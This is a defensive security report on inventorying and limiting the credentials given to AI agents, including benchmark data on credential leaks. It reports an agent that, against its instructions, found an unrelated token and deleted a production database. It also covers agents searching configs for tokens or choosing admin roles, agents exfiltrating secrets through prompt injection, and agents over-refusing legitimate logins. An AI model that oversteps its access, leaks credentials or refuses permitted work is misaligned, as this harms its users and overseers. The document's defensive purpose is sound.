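# The leaked-credential test: assessing what an attacker could do with every token given to an AI agent

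## What the test asks and what a reader needs to know first

In the leaked-credential test, a team lists every credential that an AI agent holds or can reach, assumes that an attacker has them all, and works out what damage the attacker could do. A credential is any secret that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, an API key or a private key. The test is a form of threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone could attack a system and what they would gain. The team deliberately ignores how the attacker got the credentials, because real agents have leaked them by several routes and the damage hardly depends on which.

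### A calendar assistant with too much access

An AI assistant might find free slots in someone's Google Calendar, book meetings and email the other people to confirm. To do this, it holds a token, a credential that a service issues so that software can act on an account without the account's password. Each such token comes with scopes, the permissions that the service attaches when it issues the token. One token can cover several Google services, with a different level of access to each.

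Suppose the developer asked for the broadest scopes available. According to Google, the full calendar scope lets an app see, edit, share and permanently delete every calendar the user can access, and the full Gmail scope lets it read, compose, send and permanently delete all of the user's mail.

Someone who copies the token can send requests straight to Google, which carries out whatever the token permits, even though the assistant has never deleted a calendar and may contain no code for doing so. The attacker can therefore read and empty the user's calendar and mailbox, and write to the user's colleagues from the user's real address. They can also request password resets on other websites and read the reset links as they arrive. This is probably the worst consequence, because it gives the attacker a way into accounts outside Google.

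Cronofy, which makes calendar software, has had to explain this gap between what a product does and what its token allows. It tells customers that it has no code that can delete a calendar. It needs the full calendar scope for other jobs, such as creating calendars, and that scope also allows deletion. This is a fair answer to a customer who worries about what Cronofy will do, but deletion still counts in the leaked-credential test because someone who steals the token can use their own code to delete calendars.

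Google also offers a scope for viewing and editing events, and a narrower one for only viewing them. A team running the test on this assistant would ask whether either scope would be enough, and whether the assistant needs to read mail to send a confirmation.

### What an agent is and what it carries

An agent is a language model that has tools and credentials and chooses its own actions to complete a task. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe agents as hybrids of AI models and ordinary software. The model plans and picks the next step, and tools carry it out. Some tools fetch information, for example by searching or reading files, and others change things, for example by sending email or running a command.

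The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns "book Tuesday at three" into a request to the calendar service, which rejects requests without a valid credential. So each new service an agent uses usually requires at least one more credential.

Much of the table below involves OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password. The app commonly sends a short-lived access token with each request and uses a longer-lived refresh token to get new access tokens. Revoking a credential means making it invalid before it would otherwise expire.

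| Credential | What it is for | How long it usually lasts | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Identifies a customer or project to a service, often for billing | Often has no expiry date | The account's owner or administrators; the service |
| Personal access token | Lets scripts act as a particular user, for instance on a code-hosting site | Until the date set at creation, if there is one | The user; the service; sometimes the user's organisation |
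| OAuth access token | Lets an app act on an account for a short time | About an hour | The service; the user, by disconnecting the app, though on some services it works until it expires |
| OAuth refresh token | Obtains new access tokens | From days to indefinitely | The user, by disconnecting the app; the service |
| Service-account key | Proves the identity of an account that belongs to software instead of a person | Often indefinitely, unless an administrator sets a limit | Administrators of the cloud project |
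| SSH key | Logs in to servers and code repositories | An ordinary key has no expiry date | Whoever controls the list of accepted keys on each server or site |
| Session cookie | Keeps a browser signed in to a website | From minutes to weeks, as the website's operator decides | The operator; usually the user, by signing out |

These are common practices more than fixed rules, and the differences between organisations matter when a team fills in its own list. GitHub, in *Token expiration and revocation*, recommends an expiry date on personal access tokens but leaves the choice to the user. Some organisations require one. Under the US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Automated PAT Expiration* policy, every such token expires after 90 days.

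Refresh tokens vary even more. Google's expire after seven days for most apps still in testing with outside users. Google also limits each app to 100 live refresh tokens per account, and cancels the oldest without warning when the app requests another. An administrator of a Google Cloud organisation can make users sign in again after a set period of one to 24 hours, which also cuts off apps that hold those users' cloud access.

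Revoking a GitHub token is permanent, so the agent that relied on it stops working until someone issues a replacement. Anyone who may have to revoke a token in an emergency will want to know this in advance.

### Why a stolen token works

An OAuth access token is usually a bearer token. Anyone who has a bearer token can use it in any way that any other holder can, without having to prove possession of a cryptographic key (Jones and Hardt, 2012).

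The app adds a line to its web request containing the word "Bearer" and the token, which is a string of characters. If the token is valid and covers the requested operation, the server carries out the request without checking who sent it. API keys and session cookies normally work similarly.

The error codes that Jones and Hardt set out for a refused request are a neat guide to what can stop a thief. One covers a token that has expired, that someone has revoked, or that is malformed or otherwise invalid. Another covers a token whose scope is too small for the request. A thief with a genuine token has no trouble with its format, which leaves expiry, revocation and scope. Nearly everything a team can do to limit the harm from a stolen bearer token works through one of those. (Some services add further checks, for instance on the network address a request comes from, but a team should confirm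 such a check before counting on it.)

Jones and Hardt require encryption when a token is sent across the network, but this does not protect copies in a log file or in the text an agent has read. They therefore advise against putting tokens in web addresses, which browsers and servers record in their histories and logs.

They also recommend that access tokens last an hour or less, to reduce the impact of a leak. But their own sample of a server's reply contains an access token valid for 3,600 seconds and, on the next line, a refresh token. An attacker who copies only the access token can use it for an hour at most, but one who copies the whole reply may be able to keep getting new access tokens for as long as the refresh token lasts. For many apps the attacker would also need the client secret, a kind of password for the app itself, but that is often stored on the same machine.

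Unlike a token, an SSH or service-account private key is never sent with the request. The software uses the key to sign a message, and for a service account, Google exchanges the signed message for an access token. An eavesdropper on the network learns nothing useful, but someone who copies the key file can sign messages as the owner. For the test, a copied key is therefore as bad as a copied token, and usually worse because it lasts longer.

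### Where the question comes from

The reasoning is much older than AI agents. In 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which each program and each user should work with the smallest set of privileges that will do the job. They wanted mainly to limit the damage a program could do through an accident or an error. The principle also leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege. Their glossary includes an ancestor of the bearer token called a capability, an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter's right to an object. Making a ticket unforgeable doesn't stop a thief from using a copy of it.

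The other idea behind the test is to assume a breach. Companies long defended the edge of their network and trusted most of what was inside it. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the case against this in 2004, and the analyst John Kindervag later coined the name "zero trust" for the alternative. In *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), written for the US standards agency NIST, Rose, Borchert and colleagues have defenders assume that an attacker is already present in their environment. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) uses almost the same wording.

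Microsoft extends the assumption of breach to identities, treating them too as already compromised. Microsoft's *Introduction to Zero Trust* pairs the assumption with minimising the blast radius, which is everything an attacker could read, change, destroy or spend after taking over a credential or system. The assumption is a way to make people plan for the aftermath of a breach, not a claim that one has happened. The leaked-credential test applies it to one token at a time.

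The closest thing to an official statement of the test for agents is in OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for heads of security. The guide lists four places where threat modelling can often start. The first is "Tasks, keys, and tokens", which it describes as the core credentials that an agent uses and an attacker might exploit. It tells readers to ask which services would suffer "if a given token was stolen or misused", and which scopes and boundaries could limit the harm. "Misused" also covers harm an agent does with a token nobody has stolen, but the leaked-credential test is much weaker on that problem.

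OpenAI doesn't name the exercise and says little about how to do it. Security teams often call similar work a blast-radius assessment, but there is no standard term, so this report uses the plain description "leaked-credential test."

OpenAI uses "effective blast radius" for the harm that remains possible after security controls are applied. That is a sensible measure for an agent, but it can mislead a team assessing what a thief could do with a stolen token. Suppose an agent drafts replies to customers and a person must approve each one before it is sent. If the mail service enforces the approval, the thief needs it too. But if only the harness enforces it, the thief can skip it by using the token directly with the mail service. A team running the test can count only the controls that would still apply to someone who has only the credential.

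### What is different about an agent

A stolen token does the same harm whether it came from an AI agent or an old payroll script, so the test arguably isn't specific to AI, and companies should already be running it on every automated account they own. But agents put more credentials in one place, expose them to more people who might try to get at them, and make it harder to infer much from the software's purpose.

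A payroll script connects to a payroll database and perhaps a bank, while an agent may have access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Microsoft warns that each of an agent's connections can look low-risk on its own even though the combination allows actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Microsoft also describes how access can grow when a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because it is quick, then grants wider write access than intended so that the agent can fix the problems it finds. Few teams go back to check, so an inventory from six months ago may not match the agent's current access.

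An attacker can also control an agent through what it reads. Kim and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document and the agent retrieves and follows them. The attacker needs no access to the agent or the company's network, only a way to get text in front of the agent. If the agent reads incoming mail, anyone with the address can do that. Hostile input can also take control of ordinary software through bugs, which developers can find and fix, but prompt injection exploits what an agent is designed to do, which is to read text and act on it.

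Agents also pick their own actions. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Conventional software would stop, because renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may reason that renewing the subscription will let invoice processing continue and try to pay, although signing a contract was never part of its task. An auditor therefore can't list with confidence every request an agent will make, as they could by reading a conventional program. The permissions on the agent's credentials are a much firmer limit on what it can do, which is a good reason to start with them.

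### The steps in order

1. **List.** Write down every credential that someone gave the agent on purpose, and every other one it could find or obtain from where it runs, such as a key in a configuration file on the same machine.
2. **Resolve permissions.** For each credential, establish its effective permission: what the service will in fact let the holder do, whatever the scope's label suggests.
3. **Estimate the damage.** Work out what an attacker could read, change, destroy or spend before the credential expires or someone revokes it.
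4. **Reduce.** Remove credentials the agent can do without, narrow the rest, shorten their lives, or move them where the agent never holds them.
5. **Drill.** Revoke a credential for real, and time how long it takes before the old one stops working.
6. **Repeat.** Run the test again when the agent changes. OpenAI recommends a fresh review whenever an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new environment that could change its impact.

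## Is it reasonable to assume that every credential leaks?

The assumption is reasonable as a precaution, although it is false as a prediction. No study has found that every credential leaks, and in most experiments agents keep most of their secrets. But researchers have measured leaks often enough, and by enough unrelated routes, that a team can't safely leave a credential out of the test just because the agent holding it seems careful. Outside experiments, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, lost an API key in March 2026 to an attacker who asked an agent for it, and in 2025 thieves used tokens stolen from Salesloft's Drift chatbot to access other companies' data.

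### Passwords typed into phishing pages

The most direct test is *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, October 2026). It gave seven models the passwords and personal records for accounts at 15 fictional services, along with tools for opening web pages and submitting forms, all in a closed-off test environment. It counted a leak only if the agent submitted some of this data to an unauthorised page, regardless of what the agent said it had done.

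In the directed setting, the user gives the agent a web address and asks it to sign in to a named service. In the autonomous setting, the agent has all the stored account details and sorts an inbox. The user doesn't ask it to sign in, but one email, mixed in with unrelated ones, prompts it to. There were 512 directed scenarios and 256 autonomous ones, half of them phishing and half legitimate.

Each phishing scenario contained one of eight cues that could give it away:

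- a misspelled domain name
- the wrong ending on the domain name
- a bare IP address instead of a name
- look-alike characters
- the service's name placed under an unrelated domain
- a page whose branding doesn't match its host
- an unencrypted connection
- a certificate warning before the login form

Every phishing scenario had a matching legitimate version without the cue, so Ahmed and colleagues could also measure the false refusal rate, the share of legitimate runs in which the agent never submitted a form.

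| Model | Directed: leaks | Directed: false refusals | Autonomous: leaks | Autonomous: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

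The seventh model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had the highest leak rate in the directed setting, at 76.7%. Every model leaked in both settings.

Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% in the directed setting to 1.8% in the autonomous one, but its false refusals of genuine requests rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. Ahmed and colleagues also average the share of phishing runs an agent handled safely with the share of legitimate runs it acted on. An agent that ignored every login page would leak nothing but score only 50% on this measure. Opus 4.8 scored 81.1% in the directed setting and 54.9% in the autonomous one, so it had become more reluctant to act without getting better at telling real pages from fake ones. A company would probably struggle to keep the leak rate that low, because people who set up an agent to handle bills and account notices will push it to act when it doesn't.

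"False refusal" is a slightly harsh name, since it covers any run without a submission, even one where the agent checks with the user first. In a further set of 768 phishing scenarios, each with a genuine task to do at the real site, Opus 4.8 leaked nothing and never signed in at the real site, but it flagged the request in 722. A user who never asked the agent to sign in anywhere might well prefer a flag to a sign-in.

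The leak rates also need careful interpretation, because many of the leaks happen when the page is at the service's real address but the connection is unencrypted. Opus 4.8 submitted its secrets in 90.6% of these directed cases, compared with 9.4% for misspelled domains. To steal a password sent over an unencrypted connection, an attacker has to intercept the network traffic, which is harder than setting up a fake website. Excluding these cases lowers the directed leak rate to about 23% for Opus 4.8 and about 10% for Sonnet 5.

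A simple check can also reduce leaks, which the averages don't show. With no added guidance, Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 46.9% of directed phishing runs and left 18.8% of legitimate logins undone. When the researchers gave the agent the official domain and told it to compare that with the page's domain, leaks fell to 12% and false refusals to zero. Most of the remaining leaks were probably over unencrypted connections, which made up one in eight phishing scenarios and can't be caught by comparing domain names. Five of the seven models improved on both measures with this check, so reducing leaks doesn't always require giving up useful work.

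All of this evidence concerns passwords and personal data. An agent rarely has a reason to type an API token into a web form, so the rates are only a rough guide to the risk for tokens, which tend to leak in more ordinary ways.

### Leaks without an attacker

One common way credentials leak is through a leftover line of test code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined skills, which are add-ons that combine written instructions for a model with scripts for it to run. The researchers sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the SkillsMP marketplace and searched them for risky handling of credentials. They then ran the 3,156 suspicious ones in a sandbox stocked with fake credentials, three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions planted in the material the skill read. Three of the researchers reviewed the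 1,427 skills that still looked suspicious and confirmed that 520 of them leaked credentials, with 1,708 separate issues among them. They judged 83 of these skills malicious and the other 437 careless.

Debug logging caused 1,007 (73.5%) of the 1,371 vulnerabilities that the researchers attributed to carelessness. To check that a login works, a developer adds a line that prints the token, then forgets to remove it. When the developer runs the script by hand, only they see the token. When an agent runs it, the harness captures whatever the script prints and adds it to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output, so that the model can tell whether the script worked. Anyone who can question the model may then be able to get the token by asking for it. Chen and colleagues found a Google Workspace skill that printed both the access token and the refresh token.

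A secret in the model's context can spread further. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a paper that evaluates a vendor's product for keeping keys away from models, lists places where copies can end up, including logs of the agent's steps, messages to other agents and answers shown to users.

The 520 skills make up 3.1% of the sample. Someone who installed 20 skills at random would have about a 46% chance of getting at least one affected skill. This only illustrates how small rates add up, since people don't choose skills at random and popular ones may be better maintained. A token in a model's context also hasn't yet been stolen. Still, leaks of this kind are hard to undo. After developers removed hard-coded credentials from their skills, the credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the code. Deleting a leaked secret from the original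 is therefore not enough, and someone has to revoke it.

Even with sound tools, agents copy credentials to places where they don't belong. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with no attacker present. They connected five models to eight tool servers, including a file system, a database and a browser, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give agents tools. They planted fake credentials in the data, set 147 tasks, and searched 3,615 recorded runs for those exact strings in new places.

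Li and colleagues separately counted tasks that can't be done as instructed without copying secrets, such as copying an entire project. On tasks that asked only for something like a summary or a report, agents still copied credentials to the destination in 11.5% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 41.3% with MiniMax-M2.7, the lowest and highest rates among the five models. The route the material took affected the rate more than the choice of model did. On these tasks, GPT-5.4 copied credentials in 66.7% of runs that moved material from a web page into local storage, and in none that moved it from file to file.

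Detailed instructions with examples cut GPT-5.4's rate of copying from 13.9% to 0.3%, and it completed about as many tasks as before. A brief privacy reminder did much less. With MiniMax-M2.7, even the detailed instructions only roughly halved the overall rate, so a team can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another. The tasks were also invented for the study, and a credential copied into a second file hasn't necessarily been stolen, though a thief then has another copy to find, perhaps in a folder that more people can open.

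People publish many secrets themselves. Developers added 28.65 million new ones to public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets. The number of commits, or saved code changes, grew by 43%, so secrets per commit fell slightly. Commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a leak rate of 3.2%, against 1.5% for all public commits. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool alone, because a developer still decides what to publish. Commits made with Claude Code may also differ from others in size and type of project.

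GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in public MCP configuration files, which specify how an agent connects to its tools, and confirmed that 2,117 of them were valid. More worryingly, over 64% of the credentials that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026, so a working credential could have been stolen years ago.

### Attacks that arrive through the user

In February 2026, during a controlled exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into running Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The agent sent the employee's Amazon cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. All the runs used the same prompt, so the 96% rate measures how reliably the agent complied once the employee had been fooled, not how often employees fall for such tricks.

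Anthropic's defences inside the model rely on what the user seems to want, and here the user had entered the instruction. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. That seems right, and it suggests that making the model more suspicious would help only so much. Anthropic also thinks that only controls outside the model would have worked, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

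Anthropic's figures for prompt injection are far more encouraging. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. These rates are good reason to doubt that any particular agent will leak its credentials in a given week. But an attacker can send email in bulk, and if each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success.

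Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, describe tests with the open-source agent OpenClaw at the identity-software company Okta. They asked one agent to fill in an enquiry form on a made-up pie business's website. In the email field, it entered its whole credential store, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub token, although nobody had attacked it. The agent ran on a small model built to work without the usual safeguards, so the case is a poor guide to mainstream products.

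Some agents running on Claude models refused risky requests, but others exposed tokens. One handed over the refresh token for a Gmail account when asked, then immediately warned that the token was exposed and needed to be revoked. In another test, a Claude-based agent agreed to show a token only on the computer's own screen, but after a restart it sent a screenshot of that screen to the chat. The last test assumed that the attacker had already taken over the user's account on Telegram, the chat app used to control the agent, which gave the attacker a large advantage. Kirk and Daly report cases without rates, and Okta sells products for this problem, so the tests show that such leaks can happen but provide little evidence of how often they do.

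The pie-shop case does support one part of the premise that may look excessive, which is that the attacker gets every credential at once. GitGuardian's data also support it. The company analysed 6,943 machines compromised by the Shai-Hulud 2 malware campaign and found 33,185 different secrets, or nearly five per machine.

### The objection from likelihood

Teaching material from the University of Wisconsin–Madison gives the usual definition of risk, the likelihood of a threat multiplied by its impact, and recommends sorting threats by the result. The leaked-credential test considers only impact, because it treats a key published on GitHub and a one-hour token in a well-guarded system as equally certain to leak. A team that took this literally could spend months trying to prevent dramatic losses that will almost surely never happen, and neglect a smaller loss that is imminent.

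The evidence partly supports the objection. Leak rates ranged from zero to 96% depending on the model and the attack, and some simple measures lowered them a great deal. Ignoring these findings would be a mistake.

But the assumption is a way to find out what damage a stolen token could do, not a prediction that it will be stolen. The possible damage is the same whether the chance of theft is 1% or 90%. A team that starts with likelihood may never examine a token it considers safe, and so may miss that the calendar assistant's token can also empty a mailbox. Shostack + Friends, a threat modelling blog, warns that when people set priorities early, they pick the threats that come to mind first, misjudge how likely or serious the others are, and may stop looking after finding a few that seem important.

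Security planners for power grids and similar systems made the same choice before AI agents existed. Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021) assumes that a network targeted by a skilled and determined attacker "can and will be penetrated". The lab's *CCE Phase 1 4 Reference Document* (2023) explains that in the first phase of the method, planners concentrate on the impact of each possible event and set aside questions such as whether anyone intends to cause it.

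It is also much easier to establish what damage a stolen token could do than how likely it is to be stolen. A company can usually find out what a token permits by reading the service's documentation and making a few test requests. The chance of theft depends on the model, the user's instructions, the tools and the attacker's patience, and no published benchmark covers a particular company's agent and staff.

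Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the damage an agent could do has grown with its access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. A team that tracked only leak rates could wrongly conclude that its agents were getting safer.

### When likelihood comes back in

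Once every credential has a damage estimate, the likelihood of theft helps the team decide what to fix first. Suppose one credential could cost the company $500,000 if stolen, but belongs to a nightly job that reads only an internal database. Another could cost $100,000 and belongs to an agent that answers email from the public. If the team estimates the chance of theft over the next year at 1% for the first and 20% for the second, the expected losses are $5,000 and $20,000, so the email agent comes first. Real probabilities would be little better than guesses, so low, medium and high are probably the most precise ratings a team could justify.

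Some facts are a better guide to how likely a credential is to leak than a model's benchmark score: whether outsiders can put text in front of the agent, whether the secret ever enters the model's context, and how many copies exist. A broker, a separate service that adds the credential to approved requests, can keep the secret out of the context. A credential with no expiry date also gives a thief more time to find and use a copy.

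A credential that seems unlikely to leak should move down the list but stay on it, because the estimate may be wrong and the agent's work may change. Expected loss is a poor guide to damage that the company couldn't survive or reverse, such as the deletion of its only backups. A 1% chance of that deserves attention before a 20% chance of an expensive but recoverable problem. If a fix takes five minutes, such as revoking a token that nobody uses, the team should make it straight away and skip the estimate.

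## Listing the credentials an agent holds and can reach

The list has to cover both the credentials granted to the agent, such as the calendar assistant's token, and those it can reach from where it runs, such as a key that a developer left in a script on the same laptop. A team can usually list the granted credentials from the agent's settings, but it has to search for the reachable ones. That search is easy to skip because nobody decided to give the agent those credentials.

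### A token that nobody gave the agent

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page confirms the date.

According to founder Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for a token that would allow this, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single request. Railway's API didn't require confirmation. The volume held the production database,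 and the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. (A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the guess is a plausible one.)

Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they seemed to be lost too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

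In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms the main facts but reports that Railway recovered the database. Crane confirmed the recovery, according to Tom's Hardware. The deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site backups for disasters. The company now holds volumes deleted through its API for 48 hours before erasing them, as it already did for volumes deleted through its dashboard (Railway, 2026).

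The two accounts also differ on how far Railway tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a token by operation, environment or resource, but Railway offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and a project token could be limited to one environment. The PocketOS token was the broadest kind, covering everything in the account, and Abdelwahab admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane does seem to have been right about operations, since Abdelwahab mentions no ordinary token that can only manage domains.

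Crane had created the token only to manage domains. If PocketOS had listed the credentials it had granted the agent the day before, the token wouldn't have been on the list, and anyone who remembered it could reasonably have thought it had nothing to do with staging. A search of the files the agent could read would probably have found it. Someone would still have had to discover that the token could delete a database. The next step of the test checks for such permissions, but only for tokens that have already been found.

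Nobody stole this token, so it didn't strictly leak, but malware on the same computer could have read the same file and sent the same request.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case similar to PocketOS, in which an agent inside Anthropic hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Auto mode, which has a separate model check the agent's actions, blocks such searches by default. Reachable credentials still belong on the list when a team uses auto mode, because it missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands in the tests reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a thief who copies a file from the machine bypasses it.

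### Starting with what was granted

The team should go through the agent's tools and connectors and write down the credential behind each. It should also list any keys in the agent's own configuration, including the key it uses to call the model, which is easy to forget. *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), by a group within the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, reports that most model providers still required an API key for direct access as of March 2026. Whoever runs the company's cloud account can say which service accounts the agent uses.

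Some credentials given to an agent aren't stored on any machine the company owns. Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025), in *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, examined outside companies' plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff. They found that 75% supported API keys, 20% a username and password, and 5% OAuth. Customers had to give these credentials to Microsoft, which stored them on its servers. Searching the company's laptops would not find them, so the list has to start from the agent's connectors.

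Old logins belong on the list even if the agent seems to have stopped using them. Winterford and colleagues describe an unofficial tool server for Atlassian's products that reads its logins from a .env file, a text file of settings. If the file contains several, a password takes priority over a personal access token, and both take priority over OAuth. If a company switched to OAuth but left the old password in the file, its agent could still be using the password.

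It also helps to compare the list with the services' own records. Many services show an account's owner which tokens exist and which apps have access, which can reveal credentials left over from abandoned trials.

### Searching from where the agent runs

Someone should then search the machine or container where the agent runs, using the agent's account, because an administrator may see different files and settings. GitGuardian advises developers to assume that an agent can use anything it can read.

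| Where to look | What may be there |
|---|---|
| Environment variables | Keys that programs load when they start |
| .env files, shell profiles, old scripts and notes | Keys that someone pasted in to get a job done |
| Cloud command-line tools | A saved login with the access of whoever last signed in |
| Tool-server configuration | API keys and database passwords for the agent's tools |
| Package-manager settings | Tokens for downloading private code or publishing new versions |
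| Key stores and SSH folders | Private keys and saved passwords |
| Browser profiles | Session cookies for sites where the user is signed in |
| Build systems and containers | Secrets for testing and deploying software |
| Documents, tickets and chat | Passwords that colleagues sent each other |

Searching for a single file name can miss credentials for tool servers. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 85.2% of the 1,687 projects it could classify set up their servers through files, but the most common name, mcp.json, accounted for only 30.7%. Another 8.8% used a database as well as files. It is safer to search file contents for words such as "token" and "Authorization", and to check separately whether the application keeps settings in a database.

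An agent with its own user account may still be able to read configuration files that hold credentials. Winterford and colleagues found that Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code let any user of the computer read their configuration files by default. Similarly, an agent that can run Docker's "inspect" command may be able to read the secrets passed to a container.

Build systems need their own search, even if the team has already checked the developer's laptop. GitGuardian found that 59% of the machines compromised in the Shai-Hulud 2 campaign were build runners, which test and deploy code automatically. It also found that about 28% of leaks began entirely outside code repositories, in places like Slack and Jira, and that these were more likely to be critical. An agent that can read the company's Slack can reach every password pasted into a channel it can see.

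One credential can lead to others, and some may not exist until the agent creates them. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, it chose a cloud role with full administrative control, and auto mode stopped it. The list should include any permission to create tokens, grant roles or read a password vault. The team can trace these permissions to further credentials until it finds no new ones, though for a large vault it is more practical to make one entry and attach a list of what the agent can open.

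Searching for credentials can itself leak them. If the agent runs the search, any key it prints goes into the model's context, so a person should run it instead, using commands that print only names and locations. In the Bash shell, `compgen -e` lists the names of environment variables without their values, and `grep -l` lists the files that contain a word without showing the matching line.

A secret scanner, a program that looks for strings resembling credentials, can search far more files than a person. It is good at finding keys in a recognisable format, but less good at finding a password in an ordinary sentence, and it generally won't detect that an agent can grant itself a new role. For one agent on one laptop, a scan and a few hours of manual checking are probably enough. With hundreds of machines, a scanner is the only realistic way to begin, and people can then concentrate on browsers,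 cloud roles and chat.

Some scanners also test whether each secret they find still works. A test that fails or can't be run is a poor reason to drop a secret from the list, because many secrets can't be checked automatically. GitGuardian reports that teams that prioritise only verified secrets miss 46% of the critical ones.

### What to record

Each credential gets one row, no matter how many copies exist. The table shows how PocketOS could have filled in the row for its Railway token before the incident.

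| Field | What to write | The PocketOS token |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The label or ID that the service shows for it | Whatever label it had in Railway |
| Granted or reachable | How the agent comes to have it | Reachable |
| Owner | The person who answers for it | Jer Crane, who created it |
| Issuing service | Where it works | Railway |
| Purpose | The job it was made for | Adding and removing custom domains |
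| Storage place | Every known copy | A file on a developer's machine |
| Expiry | A date, or "none" | Long-lived; exact date to be checked |
| Other users | People, scripts and agents that rely on it | Anyone or anything that manages domains |
| How to revoke it | Who can do it, where, and what will stop working | Delete it in Railway's settings; domain changes need a new token |

The list should never include the secrets themselves, because that would make it a very valuable target for attackers. Even without them, an attacker could use the list to learn where to look, so only people who need it should have access.

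What the credential can really do gets a column of its own, which stays empty until the team has checked each credential's permissions.

The storage field is often the longest. In the Shai-Hulud 2 data, each working secret appeared in an average of eight places on the same machine, according to The Hacker News (2026). Some copies also leave the machine. Backups may include configuration folders, and *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) notes that the coding agent Cline keeps tool credentials in a settings file that syncs to the cloud.

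"Short-lived" is too vague an entry for a token's expiry. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group have seen companies store agent tokens that last four months. The owner matters because, as Winterford and colleagues point out, a fixed API token often belongs to the person who created it, so deleting that person's account when they leave can delete the token and break whatever depends on it.

### Credentials borrowed from employees

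Many agents use an employee's credentials. The employee may give the agent a password or an API key, or run it in a browser where they are already signed in. The OpenID Foundation's group calls this the most pressing threat to agent systems today. Its members describe private equity firms whose AI assistants sign in to email and SharePoint as the firm's partners while examining possible acquisitions, and insurers whose agents decide claims while signed in as human adjusters. The group gives no figures for how common this is. People probably do it because the employee's access already works, while a separate account for the agent may take weeks to approve.

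When an agent uses an employee's credentials, everything it does appears under the employee's name in the services' logs. If something goes wrong, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the employee, the agent or a thief did it.

When an agent borrows an employee's credential, the team should list it with the agent's own credentials, mark it as borrowed, and name the employee as its owner. The team then has to assess everything the employee can do with it, even if the agent only uses it to read one folder. Revoking it may also lock the employee out of their work, so the team should record how the employee would keep working.

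An OAuth connection in an employee's name is easier to revoke than a shared password, but it can be just as powerful. In the remote tool servers that Winterford and colleagues assessed, the agent got the same access as the user who authorised it. That limits the agent to what its user can do, which is still a lot if the user is the finance director. Both the OpenID Foundation's group and OpenAI want agents to have identities separate from those of employees. Until they do, the list has to include the credentials that agents borrow from employees.

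### One agent or all of them

A company listing its agents' credentials for the first time should probably start with one agent, ideally one that reads text from outsiders and can change something important. A full list for one agent is more useful than a vague list for 50, and making it will teach the team where its developers tend to leave keys.

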